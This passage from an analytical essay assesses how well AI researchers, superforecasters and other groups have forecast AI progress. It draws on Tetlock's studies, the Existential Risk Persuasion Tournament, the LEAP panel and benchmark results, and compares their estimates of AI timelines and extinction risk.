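A forecast with a 50% date in the 2040s leaves some probability for 2026, so one early success would not prove it wrong. The surveys' longer record in mathematics is worse. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the theorems task 50 years away. Other forecasters also expected slower progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

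### Robots as a contrary case

Errors in the other direction are most likely in robotics. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry within five and a half years and a 90% chance within ten. Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that robots still could not do it as well as the task requires. Robots have improved since then, so the 90% forecast may have come true by now, but the 50% date was at least a year too early.

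The researchers expected some physical skills too soon and mathematics far too late, so they were not simply too pessimistic about AI. These errors partly cancel in a total across all skills, but not in the date for HLMI. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest skills, and early success in mathematics brings it closer only if the same methods also speed up progress on the other skills.

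### The thirteen-year drop

The HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because the dates given by respondents who had published at the original two conferences and those who had not differed by only about three months.

The obvious explanation is that researchers learned something from the release of ChatGPT, which came between the two surveys. Not revising their forecasts after such a year would have been poor forecasting. The change also looks smaller in probabilities than in years. In the 2022 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives roughly 33% by 2047. A year later, the figure for 2047 was 50%. That is a substantial revision, but not an absurd one for people who were already very uncertain.

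Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed within a year of 2060, so the expected wait got shorter. Alexander's explanation would predict that the date would move later.

The 2022 forecast for HLMI arguably carried little information, because respondents did not know how far AI had advanced. They put tasks years away that AI could already do or would soon do, so their forecast started from an outdated picture of the technology. Part of the 13-year drop would then be a correction that better-informed respondents would have made sooner. The FAOL date supports this reading. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, when AI was advancing quickly, and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022, so some of the swing may be chance, but a planner who relied on the 2016 or 2022 date would have had to discard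 it at the next survey.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The researchers revised their forecast in a sensible direction, and the size of the revision shows that the evidence had only weakly constrained their previous one.

### From ten years to several decades

A good record over five or ten years is some evidence of skill, and Levermore thinks it should move sceptics slightly towards the researchers' longer forecasts. But Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. There is reason to expect a difference, because a researcher forecasting five years ahead can mostly extrapolate from work already under way in the labs, while the outcome over thirty years also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet, and on money, politics and regulation.

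The 32 tasks also provide fewer than 32 independent tests of the forecasts. ChatGPT met five of them at once, so whether a forecaster anticipated that advance would determine whether they were right about all five.

The long-range forecasts tested so far are also a biased selection, because only those that were too late can have been exposed as wrong. If researchers said in 2016 that something was 50 years away, its arrival in 2026 suggests that they were too pessimistic, but its absence in 2026 shows nothing. The early arrival of advanced mathematics is therefore good evidence that researchers misjudged mathematics, but weaker evidence that their other distant dates are too late, since any dates that are too early have not yet passed. Until 2036, nobody can check whether the survey's 20-year forecasts from 2016 were too early.

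## Experts compared with superforecasters

AI progress since 2022 surprised almost everyone who forecast it, so the researchers' errors don't show that anyone else would have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that domain experts forecast worse than people with proven forecasting skill. The best-known research on this is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested forecasters on politics and economics.

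### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He began collecting and checking experts' forecasts, and after almost 20 years he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists took part. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) counts some 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The difference probably comes from the question format. Each question offered three outcomes, such as low, middling or high GDP growth, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, so one question produced three numbers (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

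Tetlock scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination, which is the extent to which they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. His baseline was a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all the forecasters. Experts were no more accurate on their own subjects than on others.

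Collins points out a rarely mentioned result of Tetlock's study: Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the uninformed, did far worse than the experts. Knowledge therefore helped up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock place near the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers. If the same is true of forecasting AI, a researcher with papers at NeurIPS has little advantage over somebody who follows the field closely. But Tetlock's study had no group of proven forecasters, and while it showed that simple rules could match experts, it didn't show that other people could.

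Tetlock called the experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" if they drew on many sources and doubted themselves. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they learned more from surprises. According to Collins, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. But the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs.

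That last result supports Grace and colleagues' defence of averages. But the hedgehogs were ideologically diverse, so their extreme errors tended to cancel out. AI researchers may have more errors in common.

### How the tournaments found superforecasters

The evidence that some people forecast unusually well comes from tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to predict hundreds of events, such as a naval clash in the South China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project recruited between 2,200 and 3,900 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, including a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer. It ranked them by accuracy after the first year and called the top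 60, about 2%, superforecasters. On average, their answers were almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence analysts' answers.

The top 2% of any large group of forecasters will include some lucky people, whose scores should fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters' accuracy held up two years in a row, which is good evidence of skill. It also concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The project put its best performers in teams together, where they shared news and questioned each other's reasoning. Forecasters could also revise their answers as often as they liked, and they soon learned how events had turned out.

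ESPAI respondents have none of these advantages. They answer a questionnaire once, alone, and most of its questions will not resolve for years. Some of the gap between superforecasters and survey respondents therefore reflects working conditions rather than ability. Averaging the respondents' answers may close part of the gap. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) attributes more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams to a reduction in random error, which averaging also reduces. It also reports that forecasters who knew more about politics were more accurate, so the tournaments don't show that subject knowledge is useless.

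It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project's questions were generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. The ESPAI's most quoted questions are about a technology decades away and a catastrophe to which the median respondent gives a 5% chance. A superforecaster's record therefore provides hardly any evidence of skill at either kind of question.

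### The disagreement about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on such questions from June to October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. (Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, swaps these numbers but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question.) Participants wrote out their reasons, debated them in teams and could win money for accuracy and persuasiveness.

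The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, but only 29 AI experts answered. Their figure is close to the ESPAI's 5%, although the ESPAI question also covers permanent disempowerment.

Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the groups mostly disagreed about what such AI would do.

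Four months of debate hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits the critics' premise that people need feedback to forecast well, and it counts against the higher estimates in particular.

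But superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers, a fault that critics find in the ESPAI. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the follow-up survey described the same economic event in two ways. One question asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The other asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, without using the term. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, since it covers 30 more years. But the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The AI experts were less consistent, with medians of 15% and 5%. Forecasting skill seems to reduce this inconsistency but not eliminate it.

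### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

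The two groups' equal accuracy did not extend to AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of language models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
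| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave all four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Improvements in the same language models lay behind all four, so the results are far from independent. If they amount to a single test, they were two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which is only modest evidence that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives about 65, but that would be the right figure only if the results were independent.

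The climate questions are another reason for caution. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected more than superforecasters from both AI and climate technology, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people who work on a technology share a belief in its importance. Those higher expectations made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

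As in Tetlock's first study, individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. This is a reason to prefer a survey's combined forecast to the opinion of any one eminent researcher, and to compare it with a trend line wherever one exists.

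### Why accuracy did not settle the long-run dispute

The institute also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions held distinctive views about risks by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero.

Replacing the experts' 3% with the superforecasters' 0.38% is justified only if accuracy on short-range questions carries over to questions about extinction. If it does, and the low estimate is right, the more accurate participants should have given lower estimates. Trusting the AI experts on extinction because they foresaw more of the progress in AI requires the same assumption, but in that case the more accurate participants should have given higher estimates. Neither pattern appeared. The result therefore gives no reason to dismiss the experts' worry as poor forecasting or to defer to either group. A weak relationship could still exist, since the participants differed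 little in accuracy and 38 questions are too few to reveal much.

An earlier measure had seemed to favour the sceptics. Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the XPT rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another. Their higher scores could therefore come from familiarity with each other's views rather than any special insight into AI.

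None of this tests the ESPAI's respondents directly, because the XPT's experts were a different group and had volunteered for months of work. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also give dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Experts who were already worried about extinction may have been more likely to join and to stay.

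### The panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeats the comparison by surveying AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

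LEAP's target, AGI, is narrower than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it excludes physical tasks. AGI must outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be available to buy, and it counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has.

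The dates are also conditional on that happening before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the median expert's views, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median expert's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between these points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. LEAP's experts therefore gave a later date for a mostly easier target than the researchers surveyed in 2023, who gave 2047 for HLMI. Some of the delay may come from requiring the panel to agree, and some may come from including economists and policy researchers on it.

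The superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than the experts have. In the XPT in 2022, they expected "advanced AI", under a weaker definition, in 2060, while the nine AI experts who answered expected it in 2046. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than LEAP's experts did.

Both groups still seem to underestimate progress in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in a late-2025 LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three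 between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but a single problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

LEAP's first survey also had a wording problem. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of that year, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for the rapid scenario even though they give it no chance.

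One of the report's authors replied that asking about the panel's eventual verdict lets the institute score the answers and reward accurate ones. That is a sensible reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify how the institute reported the answers. In December 2025, after another critic, titotal, pressed the point, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

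### Scoring recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and member of the LEAP panel, ranks groups by how well they predicted recent AI progress. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also includes his own misses. For example, he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

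The evidence that the forecasts were too low is convincing, but the evidence for ranking experts above superforecasters is weaker. Todd mainly compares each group's median with the outcome, which shows who was too low but not whose probabilities were better calibrated. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and Todd assessed them in October. As with the ESPAI's long-range dates, an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, which favours whoever predicted more. The groups also differed little on at least one measure. LEAP participants forecast how long a software task, measured in skilled human working time, AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. A model had already passed three hours when that survey closed. The XPT's four AI results are better evidence for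 the ranking, because the deadlines had passed and the institute compared probabilities.

Todd also reports that the median researcher in the 2024 ESPAI expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. This can be roughly compared with the forecast of LEAP's experts, who gave a 60% chance by 2040 on an easier question, in which substantial help from AI was enough. The LEAP forecast was probably closer to what happened in 2026. For human-level AI, by contrast, the ESPAI's respondents gave an earlier date than LEAP's experts.

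Not everyone underestimated progress on the benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of the website AI Digest. The group was self-selected and mostly junior. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. These are their median forecasts.

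| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group was about right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and it underestimated revenue by almost half. Its 40% prediction for FrontierMath was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Still, people with no proven forecasting skill, predicting a year ahead, came much closer on that benchmark than Todd later did for 2026.

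Epoch AI compared the members who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups forecast the 2025 results about equally well. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. The members' forecasts of the 2025 results therefore don't show that their date for HLMI is also better than the ESPAI's 2047.
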